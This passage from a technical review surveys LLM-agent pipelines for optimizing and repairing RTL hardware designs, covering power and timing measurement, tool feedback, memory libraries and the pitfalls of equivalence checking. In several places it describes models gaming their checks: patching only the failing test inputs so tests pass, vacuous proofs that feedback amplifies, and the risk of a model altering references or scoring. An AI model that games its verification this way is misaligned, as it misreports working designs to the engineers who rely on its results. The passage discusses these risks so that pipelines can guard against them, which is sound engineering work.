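| Small processor | −53% | +9% |

Area increased by only 0.15% on average because the multiplier's large reduction offset the divider's large increase. The small designs came without testbenches, so Claude also wrote the workloads.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt POET, which searches for low-power rewrites without analysing switching patterns, and ran it with AutoGate's model and token budget. POET nearly matched AutoGate on the multiplier, but its average power saving over the six designs was only about 20%. It did not reduce dynamic power on NVDLA, where AutoGate cut it by 19%. AutoGate also saved 8% on BlackParrot, an open-source processor with over a million lines of code.

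Those figures leave out leakage. BlackParrot's total power fell by 3.6%, less than half the percentage drop in its dynamic power. One part of NVDLA used 5.5% less dynamic power, but almost all its power was leakage, so its total of 2,695 microwatts did not visibly change. A rule based on dynamic power can therefore accept an edit that makes no practical difference. It could even accept one whose extra area leaks more power than the edit saves in dynamic power.

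### Tuning to one workload

An accurate power measurement can still mislead because it covers only one kind of activity. For example, an edit that blocks the clock to a unit whenever it is idle saves power during those periods, but the gating logic uses power without saving any when the unit is busy.

Wang and colleagues saw this on two production designs that engineers had already optimized heavily. They first tuned AutoGate's edits to one workload and measured the result on 13. Then they repeated the process with two contrasting workloads as the target:

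| | Tuned to workload 1 | Tuned to workloads 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Design A, workloads improved | 9 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Design A, average change in dynamic power | −5.9% | −6.9% |
| Design B, workloads improved | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Design B, average change in dynamic power | −0.3% | −0.5% |

The 13 workloads include the ones used to tune AutoGate. The second target helped on the remaining workloads, where the count for design A rose from 8 of 12 to 10 of 11. However, it slightly reduced the saving on workload 1, from 3.7% to 2.8%.

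The averages weight all 13 workloads equally, but a chip may not run them equally often. With edits tuned to workload 1, design A used 3.7% less dynamic power on workload 1 but 10.7% more on workload 13. If a chip ran only these two workloads and they drew equal power without the edits, the edits would save power overall only if the chip spent more than 74% of its time on workload 1.

The problem is milder in NVDLA, where the saving in one part of the design was 48% on the workload used for tuning and 16% on a different one. Wang and colleagues think the risk is greatest on small designs, where the model can read both the whole circuit and the test and tailor its edits to them. This is a reason to be cautious about the 86% saving on the multiplier.

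Chang and colleagues' results are more reassuring. None of their refined designs used more power than the original on any of the three workloads they measured. Many of the registers they improved had been clocked on every cycle under all three workloads, so gating them saved power in each. AutoGate's production designs probably had few such easy savings left.

Tuning to the workload used for measurement gave the best result in only 6 of Chang and colleagues' 15 comparisons. The encryption circuit saved 68% when idle after the agents tuned it for typical use, but only 59% after they tuned it for idling. Each target leads the agents to different registers, and the model's output also varies between runs. A team could therefore reasonably try several targets and compare the final designs on all workloads.

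A pipeline can build this protection into its acceptance rule. It could weight each workload by how often the chip will run it and require the weighted power to fall, with a limit on how much power may rise on any single workload. It could also keep one workload out of the search and measure it only at the end, much as researchers test a model on data it has not trained on.

### When the synthesis tool makes an edit look better

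Synthesis tools remove some inefficiencies without help, and stronger ones remove more. If a pipeline measures edits with a weak tool, it may credit the model with improvements that a stronger tool would have made to the original anyway. Lu and colleagues tested this with 43 pairs of designs from an earlier benchmark, each consisting of an inefficient version and one that a person had improved:

| Synthesis tool | Better | Same | Trade-off | Worse |
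|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys | 24 | 13 | – | 6 |
| Commercial tool, standard effort | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Commercial tool, highest effort | 13 | 21 | 1 | 8 |

More than half of the "improved" designs were better when synthesized with Yosys, but fewer than a third were better with the commercial tool at highest effort. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Lu and colleagues judged the Yosys results only by the number of cells, which cannot show trade-offs. Similarly, of 12 rewrites by a language model, eight were better with Yosys, five with the commercial tool at standard effort, and three with it at highest effort.

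A weak tool can also cause a pipeline to reject good edits. One pair in RTL-OPT contains two versions of a circuit that adds or subtracts. The engineers' version is 29% smaller than the inefficient one when synthesized with the commercial tool but 23% larger when synthesized with Yosys.

Open-source tools are free, and anyone can repeat the measurements. *RTLScout* (2026) describes an agent guided entirely by an open-source synthesis and timing pipeline. If the chip will go through a commercial tool, though, a pipeline that searches with open-source tools should at least remeasure the final candidates with the commercial one.

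The RTL-OPT results for older models, some of them mentioned earlier, also show why good measurements cannot replace the equivalence check:

| Model | Valid syntax | Correct function | Better PPA than the starting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 75.0% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 69.4% | not stated |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1% | 61.1% | 41.7% |

Between 25% and 39% of the rewrites were invalid or not equivalent to the original. Gemini 2.5 had the same share of correct rewrites as DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek R1's rewrite of a 32-bit subtractor cut area by 9% and power by 13% but changed the circuit's function. A pipeline that measured only power, performance and area would have accepted it.

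### Small differences and lucky results

An edit can pass a rule that accepts any reduction even if the saving is too small to matter. In RTL-OPT, the engineers' version of one large register block reduces area from 8,745 to 8,744 square micrometres and power by 0.05%. When Wang and colleagues applied POET and a rule-based system called ROVER to NVDLA and BlackParrot, most changes in dynamic power were no more than 0.1% in either direction. ROVER's version of one part of NVDLA used 0.02% less dynamic power, which would satisfy such a rule.

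Such small changes may have little to do with the merit of an edit. Synthesis tools rely on heuristics, so even a harmless reordering of the code can produce a slightly different circuit. Repeating the same run usually gives the same numbers, which can make this noise hard to notice.

Searching over many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose irrelevant changes to the code shift the measured area with a standard deviation of 0.5%. If a model proposes 50 edits that have no real effect, the best will appear to save about 1.1% on average. A pipeline can guard against this by requiring a minimum improvement larger than the noise, which it can estimate by synthesizing several trivially reworded copies of the original. It can also remeasure the best edit at slightly different clock targets, where a real improvement should persist.

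Savings from separate edits do not always add up either. The system in *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* improves several regions of a design separately. It then adds the changes one at a time, starting with the most valuable, and keeps each one only if the whole design's score improves. In one case, the third change did not alter the synthesized circuit, so the system dropped it. Without this one-at-a-time check, the average area went from 1.2% below the original to 1.9% above it. A pipeline that accepts edits to separate modules in parallel should therefore measure the combined design before accepting it.

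### From synthesis to the finished layout

After synthesis, a separate tool places the cells, builds the clock network, and routes the wires. Until then, any timing figure relies on estimated wire delays, and long or crowded wires can turn out slower than estimated.

In the TicTacBench study, Wang and colleagues gave agents 30 designs that missed their clock deadlines after layout and asked for equivalent versions that met them. The agents could check timing before layout but not after it, because a full layout takes a long time. Many designs that appeared to meet the deadline before layout missed it afterwards, and the agent with the best results before layout did not have the best results after it.

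The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, met the deadline on 53.3% of the tasks. For 23% of the tasks, no agent succeeded. The agents also tended to make designs faster by making them larger. Wang and colleagues multiplied each design's area by its effective clock period, and this product got worse on average for all eight models, by 2.5% to 11.9%.

Some agents failed because they stopped as soon as the pre-layout estimate showed no violation. Wang and colleagues wrote instructions that told agents to leave a safety margin. With these instructions, the success rate rose from 53.3% to 56.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 23.3% to 36.7% for MiniMax M2.7. The margin may explain only part of the improvement, because the instructions also covered how to find and restructure slow paths.

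Layout matters especially for clock gating, because the gating cells become part of the clock network. AutoGate measured power on the synthesized netlist. Chang and colleagues also applied their acceptance rule after synthesis, but took final measurements after building the clock network, so their savings should be closer to those of a finished chip. Fourteen of their 15 target cases still met the deadline at that stage. The exception was the SD card controller tuned for idling, which missed it by 4 picoseconds in its worst run, although the original design had 140 picoseconds to spare. Requiring 20 picoseconds of slack after synthesis, for example, might have prevented this, but would also have rejected some edits that would have been fine.

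## What tool feedback adds to the loop

A pipeline's gate can use a tool result to decide whether to keep an edit, and the model can use the same result to write a better edit next time. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) describes agents that rewrite ABC, the open synthesis program, and use one equivalence check for both purposes. After each change to ABC's code, the checker compares the circuits ABC produces with the originals. If it finds a counterexample, the attempt ends before any measurement, and the counterexample goes into the plan for the next attempt.

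The gate limits which edits survive, while feedback raises the share of good edits among the proposals. If each attempt independently has a chance `p` of producing an acceptable edit, then:

```
chance of success within N attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^N
```

| Chance per attempt | Success within 3 attempts | Success within 10 attempts | Wrong edits that a sound gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | none |
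| 30% | 66% | 97% | none |

A sound acceptance check rejects every wrong edit, with or without tool feedback. Feedback makes a run more likely to find an improvement, and it helps most when there is time for only a few attempts, such as when each one needs an hour of synthesis and equivalence checking.

### Feedback through a leaky gate

If the gate is a set of tests, feedback also affects the share of accepted edits that are wrong. The CVDP testbenches missed 26% of mutants. If tests miss wrong edits at the same rate and 20% of proposals are correct, 51% of accepted edits are wrong. If feedback raises the correct share to 30% and changes nothing else, 38% of accepted edits are wrong.

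But feedback can also change which wrong edits the model writes. For example, a model might be writing the lookup table for `10 + sel*3` when the testbench tries only the `sel` values 3, 7 and 12. If the model is given the failing inputs and their expected outputs, it can correct those three lines, leave the others wrong, and pass. If such patches raised the share of wrong edits that the tests miss from 26% to 50%, 54% of the accepted edits would be wrong. That is worse than without feedback, even though the model would write more correct code. Feedback makes the accepted edits less reliable once the tests miss more than about 45% of wrong edits.

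An equivalence checker covers every input, so a patch to the line that one counterexample exposes won't pass if other lines are still wrong. The checker keeps returning counterexamples until the model has fixed every wrong line.

The pipeline can withhold some tests from the agent. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) recommends judging repairs on simulations or properties that the agent did not see during repair, and reporting what feedback it received and for how many rounds. In *Closing the Loop*, Tarighat, Gubbi and colleagues warn that feedback loops can amplify vacuous verification, in which a check passes because it tests nothing relevant. An agent that keeps changing the code until the failure disappears may accidentally produce code that passes for this reason.

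### Separating feedback from extra attempts

A model that receives feedback also gets another attempt, which helps by itself. *RTLuminate* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing feedback with retries in which the model learned only that its last version was wrong. Simulation results raised the two pass rates from 16.7% to 21.8% and from 39.1% to 44.9%. Raw assertion rules, which describe how signals should behave, helped slightly less, raising them to 20.5% and 43.6%. The rules were more useful after they were summarized.

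*REFORGE* (2026) reports 63 runs on CirFix, a collection of faulty Verilog designs. With a bare prompt, 32 runs produced at least one repair that passed the checks. Adding information about the relevant structures in the design raised this to 45. Also telling the model which check had blocked the previous round's repair raised it to 51. About two thirds of the gain came from context available before the first attempt. The benefit varied between models.

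### What the tools can return

One call to the evaluation tool in *RTLScout* returns several kinds of feedback together. The agent sees any error messages, the number of failing checks (4,185 out of 18,874,371 in one example), the area, delay and power, the slowest path, and the best result so far. Other systems add counterexamples, waveforms or detailed power reports:

| Feedback | What it contains | What the model can do with it |
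|---|---|---|
| Compiler error | The line and the kind of mistake | Correct the name or syntax |
| Counterexample | Inputs on which the two versions differ | Trace them through the code to the wrong expression |
| Waveform | The value of each recorded signal over time | Follow a wrong output back to the first wrong register |
| Critical path | The registers and logic on the slowest path | Restructure that path and leave the rest alone |
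| Power report | Where the circuit uses power, and on which activity | Add update conditions where registers waste the most |
| Reason for rejection | The check that failed or the limit that the edit broke | Decide whether to repair the edit or try another idea |

Compiler errors are the easiest feedback to use because the mistake is usually on or near the line given in the message. In LPO, for example, the model replaced an instruction that LLVM doesn't have after seeing one error message. Wrong behaviour is harder to trace because a bad value may pass through several registers and modules before it reaches an output.

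A waveform contains the information needed to find a bug's cause, but often includes too much irrelevant information. When *ChipBench* (2026) added the complete waveform file to debugging prompts, 8 models did better and 13 did worse. *SeqFeed* (2026) notes that a raw waveform shows what happened but doesn't link it to the responsible code. *RTLDetective* (2026) says large files can also fill the model's context and distract it. It uses a small model to narrow down the faulty logic before a larger one writes the repair.

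ChipArc divides the work similarly for tasks in large projects, which contain a median of 52 RTL files. An investigating model takes up to six steps to examine the logs, waveforms and mismatch reports, then writes up its findings for the repair agent. The system passed the official tests on 73 of 75 such tasks, but Wang and colleagues did not run it without the investigating model, so that model's contribution is unknown.

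*VeriPilot* (2026) reports that models repaired more designs when the prompt gave the true location of the bug. They no longer had to search for it, and they were less likely to rewrite correct logic and introduce new errors. Stronger models gained more from this kind of evidence.

For timing, the critical path identifies which logic the model should shorten. Shortening that logic helps only until another path becomes the slowest, so the model needs a new report after each accepted edit. When Xiong and colleagues removed critical-path guidance from Meta-RTL's best harness, the average score on unseen designs fell from 0.266 to 0.206.

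New timing reports can be slow to produce. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) describes agents that improve a processor core whose full synthesis takes several hours. One agent works on critical paths and has a tool that synthesizes individual submodules, so it can compare a submodule before and after an edit without waiting for the whole core. The full synthesis still follows, because a faster submodule may not make the whole core faster.

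Power reports need similar preparation. AutoGate (Wang et al.) gives each rewriting agent the power report for its module and templates for common rewrites. One template turns an implicit "keep the old value" case into an explicit update condition.

Even a short reason for rejecting an edit can be useful. An edit that fails the equivalence check and a correct edit that saves nothing both leave the current best version unchanged, but they call for different responses. The failed edit may contain a good idea with a mistake in it, while the correct one is probably not worth pursuing unless it makes a later edit possible.

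### From a counterexample to a correction

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MechMem-RTL*, give an example in which a shift register takes in one bit per clock tick, starting with the most significant. The faulty code put each new bit at the wrong end:

```verilog
q <= {data, q[3:1]};    // faulty: new bit enters on the left
q <= {q[2:0], data};    // repaired: new bit enters on the right
```

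The simulator reported that output `q` was wrong in 1,886 of 2,071 samples, beginning at time 10. That shows which signal to look at but not what is wrong with it. A short input sequence is more informative. If `q` starts at 0000 and the input bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the two versions produce:

| Tick | `data` | Expected `q` | Faulty `q` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0001 | 1000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0010 | 0100 |
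| 3 | 1 | 0101 | 1010 |
| 4 | 1 | 1011 | 1101 |

In the first row, the new bit is on the left instead of the right, and in the later rows the older bits move the wrong way. The model can infer that the shift direction is wrong and change one line. The same register also works as a counter, so the repair must not change the counting logic, and the pipeline has to rerun all the checks.

*FormalRTL* (2026) tested its debugging agent on one module of a floating-point unit and found that removing counterexamples hurt performance more than removing the tool that locates the bug or the one that simplifies the counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) likewise found that counterexamples were the main source of improvement, although its agents were learning text patterns, not designing circuits.

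Repeated correction has limits. In *FormalRTL*, the first draft of a module that adds two magnitudes was correct 35% of the time. Repair raised this to 85%, after an average of about nine rounds. Nine independent first drafts would have included a correct one 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because the number of rounds varied widely, but it suggests that some runs got stuck repairing a poor draft.

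### Dr. RTL: learning from groups of rewrites

Measuring one edit shows whether it helped, but not whether a different edit would have helped more. Dr. RTL, which Fang and colleagues released in April 2026, therefore produces several rewrites of the same design in parallel and compares their results. One agent analyses the critical paths, others write the rewrites, and another evaluates them. A full run has ten rounds of five attempts.

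Because the rewrites in a group share a starting point, differences in their results come from the rewrites themselves. If two of five versions split a long chain of comparisons into parallel branches, and both are faster than the other three, that is evidence for the strategy on this kind of code. Dr. RTL turns such comparisons into written notes that pair a code pattern with a strategy to use or avoid. Training on checker verdicts, as in LLM-VeriOpt, also compares answers within a group, but it changes the model's weights, while Dr. RTL changes only the notes in its prompt.

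Dr. RTL's gains on 20 real designs, such as the average 21% improvement in WNS, came from the whole system, so they do not show how much the library's 47 entries contributed.

In the rerun by Xiong and colleagues, Dr. RTL scored lower on the 10 unseen designs than on the 20 used to build its library, while Meta-RTL did about equally well on both sets. The library may help less on unfamiliar designs, but one run per design is weak evidence.

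### ARES: plain notes and deeper reasoning

In July 2026, Cuyckens and colleagues tested the value of such a library directly with their own optimizer, ARES. They used 21 designs to gather experience and three others for testing: the arithmetic unit of a Z80 processor, a serial port, and the control unit of an encryption core. Each version of the agent ran four times per test design, with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5:

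- The first version had no notes from other designs.
- The second had a plain list of the optimizations that had worked on the training designs.
- The third had an engineered memory built from the same experience. It recorded each edit with its context and result, listed harmful edits to avoid, merged duplicates, and ranked the entries by how well they had worked.

At equal cost, the engineered memory ended with a better design than the plain list in four of the six combinations of model and test design, and a worse one in two. Neither kind of memory did much better than no memory. If the two kinds were equally good, the engineered memory would still come out ahead in at least four of the six combinations about a third of the time by chance. The experiment gives no reason to prefer the engineered memory, but it is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

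Cuyckens and colleagues had more success with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Higher effort costs more per call, and no fixed level was best everywhere. With Opus 4.6, high effort beat medium on the serial port but lost on the other two designs at similar total cost. ARES therefore starts at medium effort and uses the tool results to decide when to pay for more. It keeps a counter, `C`:

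```
valid edit without improvement:    C = C + 1
edit that fails a check:           C = C + w
accepted edit with relative gain g: C = C × max(0, 1 - g/k)
when C reaches the limit:          use high effort for the next call, set C to 0
```

For Opus 4.6, `w` is 2.8, `k` is 5% and the limit is 3. Two valid edits without a gain bring the counter to 2. An accepted edit that improves the design by 1% lowers it only to 1.6, and a failed edit then raises it to 4.4, so the next call uses high effort. For GPT-5.5, both `w` and the limit are 4, so a single failed edit triggers high effort. Cuyckens and colleagues used the training runs to choose these values, looking for points where medium effort would bring no improvement in the next three attempts.

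The table shows how far each approach reduced the product of area, power and delay across the three test designs:

| | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed effort | 20–24% | 19–29% |
| Adaptive effort | 22–28% | 18–34% |

Adaptive effort beat every fixed level in five of the six cases and narrowly lost in the other. A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Cuyckens and colleagues started from an arithmetic unit that a model had drafted, ran the optimizer six times at medium effort, and split each run in two when it stalled. One branch stayed at medium and the other followed the adaptive rule. The adaptive branch ended with a better design every time, with an average score of 49.3 compared with 105.7 for the medium branch (lower is better). An expert's version scored 36.9. Designs in both branches had to pass an accuracy check, not an equivalence check.

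Cuyckens and colleagues also ran Dr. RTL on the encryption core's control unit. ARES reached an average product of 0.731, compared with 0.771 for Dr. RTL, and cost 35% as much. However, the score puts Dr. RTL at a disadvantage because it includes power, which Dr. RTL does not try to reduce, and the comparison covers only one design.

### ChipArc: shared repair records and fresh starts

ChipArc's results are more favourable to memory. Its agents work on several tasks at once and share records of past repair attempts. Each record contains the suspected problem, the requested action, a summary of the change and the verifier's result. The controller records both failures and successes, but only after the tools have checked the edit. It removes test names and expected values from the records, and an agent never sees records from its own task.

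To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues took 33 CVDP tasks on which the first drafts had failed, and started every run from the same failed designs. With three runs of each version, the averages were:

| | Without shared memory | With shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks repaired, of 33 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| Verifier runs | 324 | 251 |
| Model cost | $70.90 | $86.50 |

Memory helped on six tasks and hurt on none. It reduced verifier runs by 23%. However, it raised the model cost by 22% because every repair prompt includes an index of all the other tasks' records. In one run, 34 of the 56 records that agents cited described attempts that had not improved the design, so knowing what to avoid seems to be useful. Some of the gain is probably luck, since the agent cited no record in two of the ten passes that occurred only with memory.

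Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of continuing after a failed repair attempt. In 18 matched cases, starting over with new drafts solved 12, while a longer repair with the same budget solved 5. Eight cases were solved only by starting over, and one only by the longer repair. In the eight solved only by starting over, the number of changed lines was 70% to 175% of the failed design's length, so the new solution was substantially different. This fits the pattern in *FormalRTL*, where some runs seemed unable to recover from a poor draft.

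Fresh starts can use much of the model budget and produce few passes. On ChipBench, they used 28% of the budget with Kimi K3 and produced 3 of the 115 passes. With the older DeepSeek V3.2, they used 46% and produced 4 of the 101 passes.

### Why the findings on memory differ

The experiments tested different kinds of memory on different problems. In a third case, Cheng and colleagues gave six models two attempts each at repairing 48 faulty designs. Their system adds a stored repair to the prompt only when the simulator or compiler evidence matches that from the earlier failure.

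| System | Task | Notes the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Improve working designs | One document in every prompt | No dependable gain at equal cost |
| ChipArc | Repair related designs | An index, with details on request | 27.7 to 31.0 of 33, at 22% higher cost |
| MechMem-RTL | Repair designs with registers | Only repairs that match the failure | 109 to 180 of 288, with equal attempts |

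The type of task probably explains much of the difference. Textbooks cover general strategies for making circuits smaller or faster, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may gain little from reading them again. A repair record can contain facts about a particular setup that no textbook has. In one ChipArc record, the test setup could not find an output port, and adding the port moved the design on to the next stage of testing. This fix is useful on other tasks with the same conventions. ChipArc's tasks came from one benchmark and shared many conventions, whereas the ARES designs had little in common. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their records help on unrelated designs.

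How the examples are chosen may also matter. When Cheng and colleagues chose them by the similarity of their task descriptions, the system solved 107 cases, about the same as with feedback alone. Two designs with similar descriptions can fail for different reasons, so the wrong example may mislead the model. But those examples contained only descriptions and interfaces, not repairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. When their system found a matching repair, 73% of cases passed, compared with 49% when it found none. That 49% is still above the 38% for feedback alone, so either those cases were easier or something other than the stored repairs also helped.

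ARES stopped each version at the same total cost, while ChipArc spent more when it used memory. ChipArc's version without memory could have used the extra money for more fresh starts, which might have closed part of the gap.

A team that optimizes unrelated designs with a strong model can reasonably start with a plain list of past successes. A more elaborate library is worth adding only if it gives better results than the list when both use the same resources. A team that repairs many blocks from one project has more reason to store checked repairs, including the failed ones.

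## What has to be true for a pass to mean equivalence

To conclude from an equivalence checker's pass that the finished circuit will behave like the reference, a designer relies on four premises:

1. The checker is sound, meaning that it never reports equivalence where there is none, and it reads the code as the synthesis tool does.
2. Its settings are right. The input constraints, resets, clocks and list of skipped blocks match the conditions the circuit will meet.
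3. The files it checked are the ones that go on to synthesis, and the model could not alter the reference, the scripts, the constraints or the scoring.
4. It checked the assembled design, or somebody has shown that the separately checked parts add up to the same thing.

If any of these is false, a wrong edit can pass, and nothing in the log need look unusual.

### Bugs in equivalence checkers

Equivalence checkers are large programs and have bugs. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues used random testing to look for bugs in three major commercial checkers, which licence terms prevented them from naming. These tools compare RTL with a specification written in C++ or SystemC, so they are closely related to the RTL-to-RTL checkers in optimization pipelines.

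To test a checker, one has to know the right answer already. The researchers therefore used programs with no inputs, which always produce the same result:

1. Their tool, Equifuzz, writes a short random program and runs it. Suppose the result is 2.
2. It asks the checker whether the program is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 2. The answer should be yes.
3. If the checker says no, its counterexample contains the value that it calculated for the program, say 5. The researchers then ask whether the program is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs 5. If the checker says yes, it has "proved" something false.

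The study found 16 bugs, nine of which made a checker report a false equivalence. The vendors had confirmed seven of those nine by publication and had fixed some of the reported bugs during the study. In one case, the program returned 1 as a 64-bit floating-point number (3FF0000000000000 in hexadecimal), but the checker accepted a circuit that output the integer 1, which has a different bit pattern.

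Every bug needed a combination of two or three language features, so tests that try one feature at a time would have missed them all. The risk also depends on the kind of code. In 24 hours, one checker wrongly reported a difference for 176 of 6,367 small Equifuzz programs, though the same few bugs probably caused many of these errors. It did so for 13 of 2,008 programs from Csmith, which generates random plain C code. An edit that mixes unusual number formats is therefore probably more likely to trigger a bug than one that uses only common constructs.

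### When the synthesis tool reads the code differently

Even a sound checker proves something only about its own reading of the Verilog. The synthesis tool reads the same text separately and can misread it or translate it wrongly. Herklotz and Wickerson (2020), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, tested tools for FPGAs, which are chips that users configure after manufacture. Their program, Verismith, generates random Verilog, synthesizes it, and checks the netlist against the source. They reported seven distinct cases of wrong netlists, four from Yosys and three from the commercial tool Vivado. One of the Yosys bugs affected this line, in which `w` has three bits:

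```verilog
assign y = 1'b1 >> (w * 3'b110);
```

Verilog keeps only three bits of the product here. If `w` is 4, the product is 24, or 11000 in binary, and its lowest three bits are 000. The circuit should therefore shift the 1 by zero places and output 1. Yosys kept all the bits, so it shifted the 1 by 24 places and output 0.

The developers of Yosys fixed most of the reported bugs within a day, and the share of random designs that failed fell from 27% in version 0.8 to 2.3% in version 0.9. However, two later releases of Vivado each fixed some failing cases and broke others that had worked. Intel's Quartus Prime had no failures in 80,300 tests. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) reported another 11 cases of incorrect synthesis. Both studies tested FPGA tools, so they don't show how often Design Compiler, the synthesis tool that Cuyckens and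 colleagues and Xiong and colleagues used, makes such mistakes.

Tools also differ in which code they accept as legal. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) ran 1,000 generated designs through three simulators. Verilator accepted several misused operators that Icarus and ModelSim rejected, while Icarus rejected a valid labelled block that the other two accepted. A pipeline that checks syntax with one tool can therefore accept code that the next tool interprets differently or rejects.

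Undefined values cause a subtler mismatch. Besides 0 and 1, a Verilog signal can have the value `x`. In simulation, `x` means "unknown". When the code assigns `x` deliberately, a synthesis tool takes it as permission to choose whichever value is cheaper. Suppose that a model ends the lookup table for `10 + sel*3` with this line:

```verilog
default: dout <= 7'bx;
```

The original stores 55 when `sel` is 15, but the edit lets the synthesis tool store anything. A checker that treats `x` as matching every value will wrongly pass the edit. If `x` were in the original and 55 in the edit, a pass would be correct, because the original allowed any value. The checker therefore needs a one-way rule, like refinement in compilers, and the designer has to check that the settings apply it in the right direction. Herklotz and Wickerson kept undefined values out of their tests partly because such values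 can let the tool remove large sections of a design, which hides synthesis bugs.

The checker and the synthesis tool may process different code from the same file. Verilog files can contain sections that a tool includes only if a certain name is defined, and many synthesis tools define such a name automatically. If the checker doesn't define it too, a pass applies to a different version of the file from the one the synthesis tool builds.

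### Second checkers, certificates and netlists

A second checker helps to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Two proof engines that rely on the same program to read the Verilog will share its misreadings. Herklotz and Wickerson faced this problem when they tested Yosys, because they also used Yosys to prepare the designs for the equivalence check. A misreading could affect both sides of the comparison and cancel out. To address this, they compared the Yosys netlist with one from a different synthesis tool.

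*Power-Aware Simulation and Formal Equivalence for Unmodified SystemC and SystemVerilog RTL* (2026) reports running two independent formal tools on files that had already passed the simulator's own regression tests. The tools exposed three bugs in the simulator and six faults in the design, its power settings and its firmware.

Seufert and Scholl's checker outputs a certificate, an invariant that a small independent program can test, so a bug in the proof search cannot produce a false pass. The certificate covers only the circuit the checker received and would not reveal a mistake in translating the Verilog into that circuit. Another option is to prove the checker correct. Pardalos and colleagues note that researchers have done this for some synthesis tools but for only one equivalence checker, which handles very simple combinational circuits.

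The most direct defence is to compare the edit's netlist with the original RTL, since this checks both the edit and how the synthesis tool interpreted it. Cuyckens and colleagues do part of this. They prove equivalence at RTL, synthesize the edit, and then run the netlist on 10,000 random input vectors, comparing its outputs with the original's. This last step doesn't prove equivalence, so it can miss faults. Because the vectors come from a fixed seed, a fault they miss in one candidate will also go undetected in every later candidate that contains it. A formal netlist check on only the final design would close most of this gap without slowing the search.

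The circuit changes again after the netlist is produced, when place-and-route tools position and connect its components. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson point out in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines* that these tools run after most verification has finished, and that their output is too complicated to inspect by hand. A careful team would repeat the comparison after this step.

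### An input constraint that is too strict

The three-state controller from the explanation of sequential checking can illustrate how an input constraint hides a real fault. It waits in state 001. When `start` goes to 1, it reports that it is busy for two cycles, in states 010 and 100, and then returns to 001. A model proposes to simplify one line:

```verilog
s1 <= s0 & start;    // original
s1 <= start;         // edit C
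```

Edit C saves an AND gate. The original ignores `start` while it is busy, because `s0` is then 0, but edit C responds to it. Suppose an engineer believes that the rest of the chip never raises `start` while the controller is busy, and gives the checker this constraint:

```verilog
assume (!(busy && start));
```

Now `start` can be 1 only in state 001, where `s0` is 1 and `s0 & start` equals `start`. The two lines always give the same result, so the checker reports a full proof. But suppose that the block driving `start` sometimes holds it at 1 for two cycles:

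| Cycle | `start` | Original: state | Original: `busy` | Edit C: state | Edit C: `busy` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 001 | 0 | 001 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 010 | 1 | 010 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 001 | 0 | 101 | 1 |

Edit C reports busy for one cycle too many. If `start` stays at 1 for longer, edit C remains busy the whole time, while the original finishes and begins again. The checker's proof is valid for the inputs the constraint allows, so the error is in the constraint.

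The usual way to check the assumption is to turn the `assume` into an `assert` on the block that drives `start` and try to prove it there. If the proof is too difficult, it is still worth running the project's existing simulations with the assertion enabled, because a single two-cycle pulse in any of them would refute it.

### Vacuous proofs

Several constraints together can exclude far more than any one of them. Suppose someone adds a second rule to the controller's check, requiring `start` to stay at 1 for at least two cycles whenever it rises. The controller becomes busy in the second of those cycles, when the first rule requires `start` to be 0. No pulse can satisfy both rules, so the only legal input is a `start` signal that stays at 0 forever.

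The controller then never leaves state 001. The checker will pass edit B from the earlier example, which drops the second busy cycle, and it would even pass a version that holds `busy` at 0. Such a proof is vacuous because the constraints have removed every case in which the designs could differ.

Tarighat and colleagues warn that feedback loops can amplify this kind of vacuous verification. Once a version that does less passes the gate, the feedback pushes the model further in the same direction. An engineer who saw the controller shrink to almost nothing would be suspicious, but an unattended program would record a large improvement.

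Two checks catch many vacuous proofs. An engineer can use the checker to search for a legal run in which `busy` rises and falls again. If no such run exists, the constraints are too strict. The pipeline can also submit a few edits known to be wrong, such as edit B, before the search begins, and stop if the gate accepts any of them.

Both checks can miss an excessive constraint. With only the first constraint in place, both would succeed because the controller can still start and finish and the checker still rejects edit B, but edit C would also pass. A planted edit exposes an excessive constraint only if the edit's fault depends on the inputs that the constraint excludes.

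### Skipped blocks, resets and clocks

Engineers often tell a checker to skip a block, such as a memory or a part bought from another company. The checker compares the signals that enter this "black box" in the two designs and assumes that equal inputs will produce equal outputs. That assumption is reasonable only if the edit left the block's contents unchanged. Some tools can also be set to skip a block automatically when they cannot find its file. A pipeline can catch unintended skips by comparing the tool's list of skipped blocks with an approved list, and it can guard against changed contents by requiring a separate proof for any change to a skipped block's files.

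The reset settings determine where a sequential proof starts. If they apply the reset once and then hold it off, the proof doesn't cover a second reset in the middle of an operation. If they start every register at 0, the proof can miss one that nothing resets. *Power-Aware Simulation and Formal Equivalence for Unmodified SystemC and SystemVerilog RTL* describes such a fault in a timer. Its configuration register kept its value during sleep, as intended, but had no reset for the first power-on, so two of its bits started with unknown values. Formal analysis of the project exposed five faults that tests using only 0s and 1s had missed.

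Clocks need similar care in designs with more than one. If the checker makes two clocks tick together but they drift relative to each other on the chip, the proof covers only one of many possible orders of events.

### Models that change the program under proof

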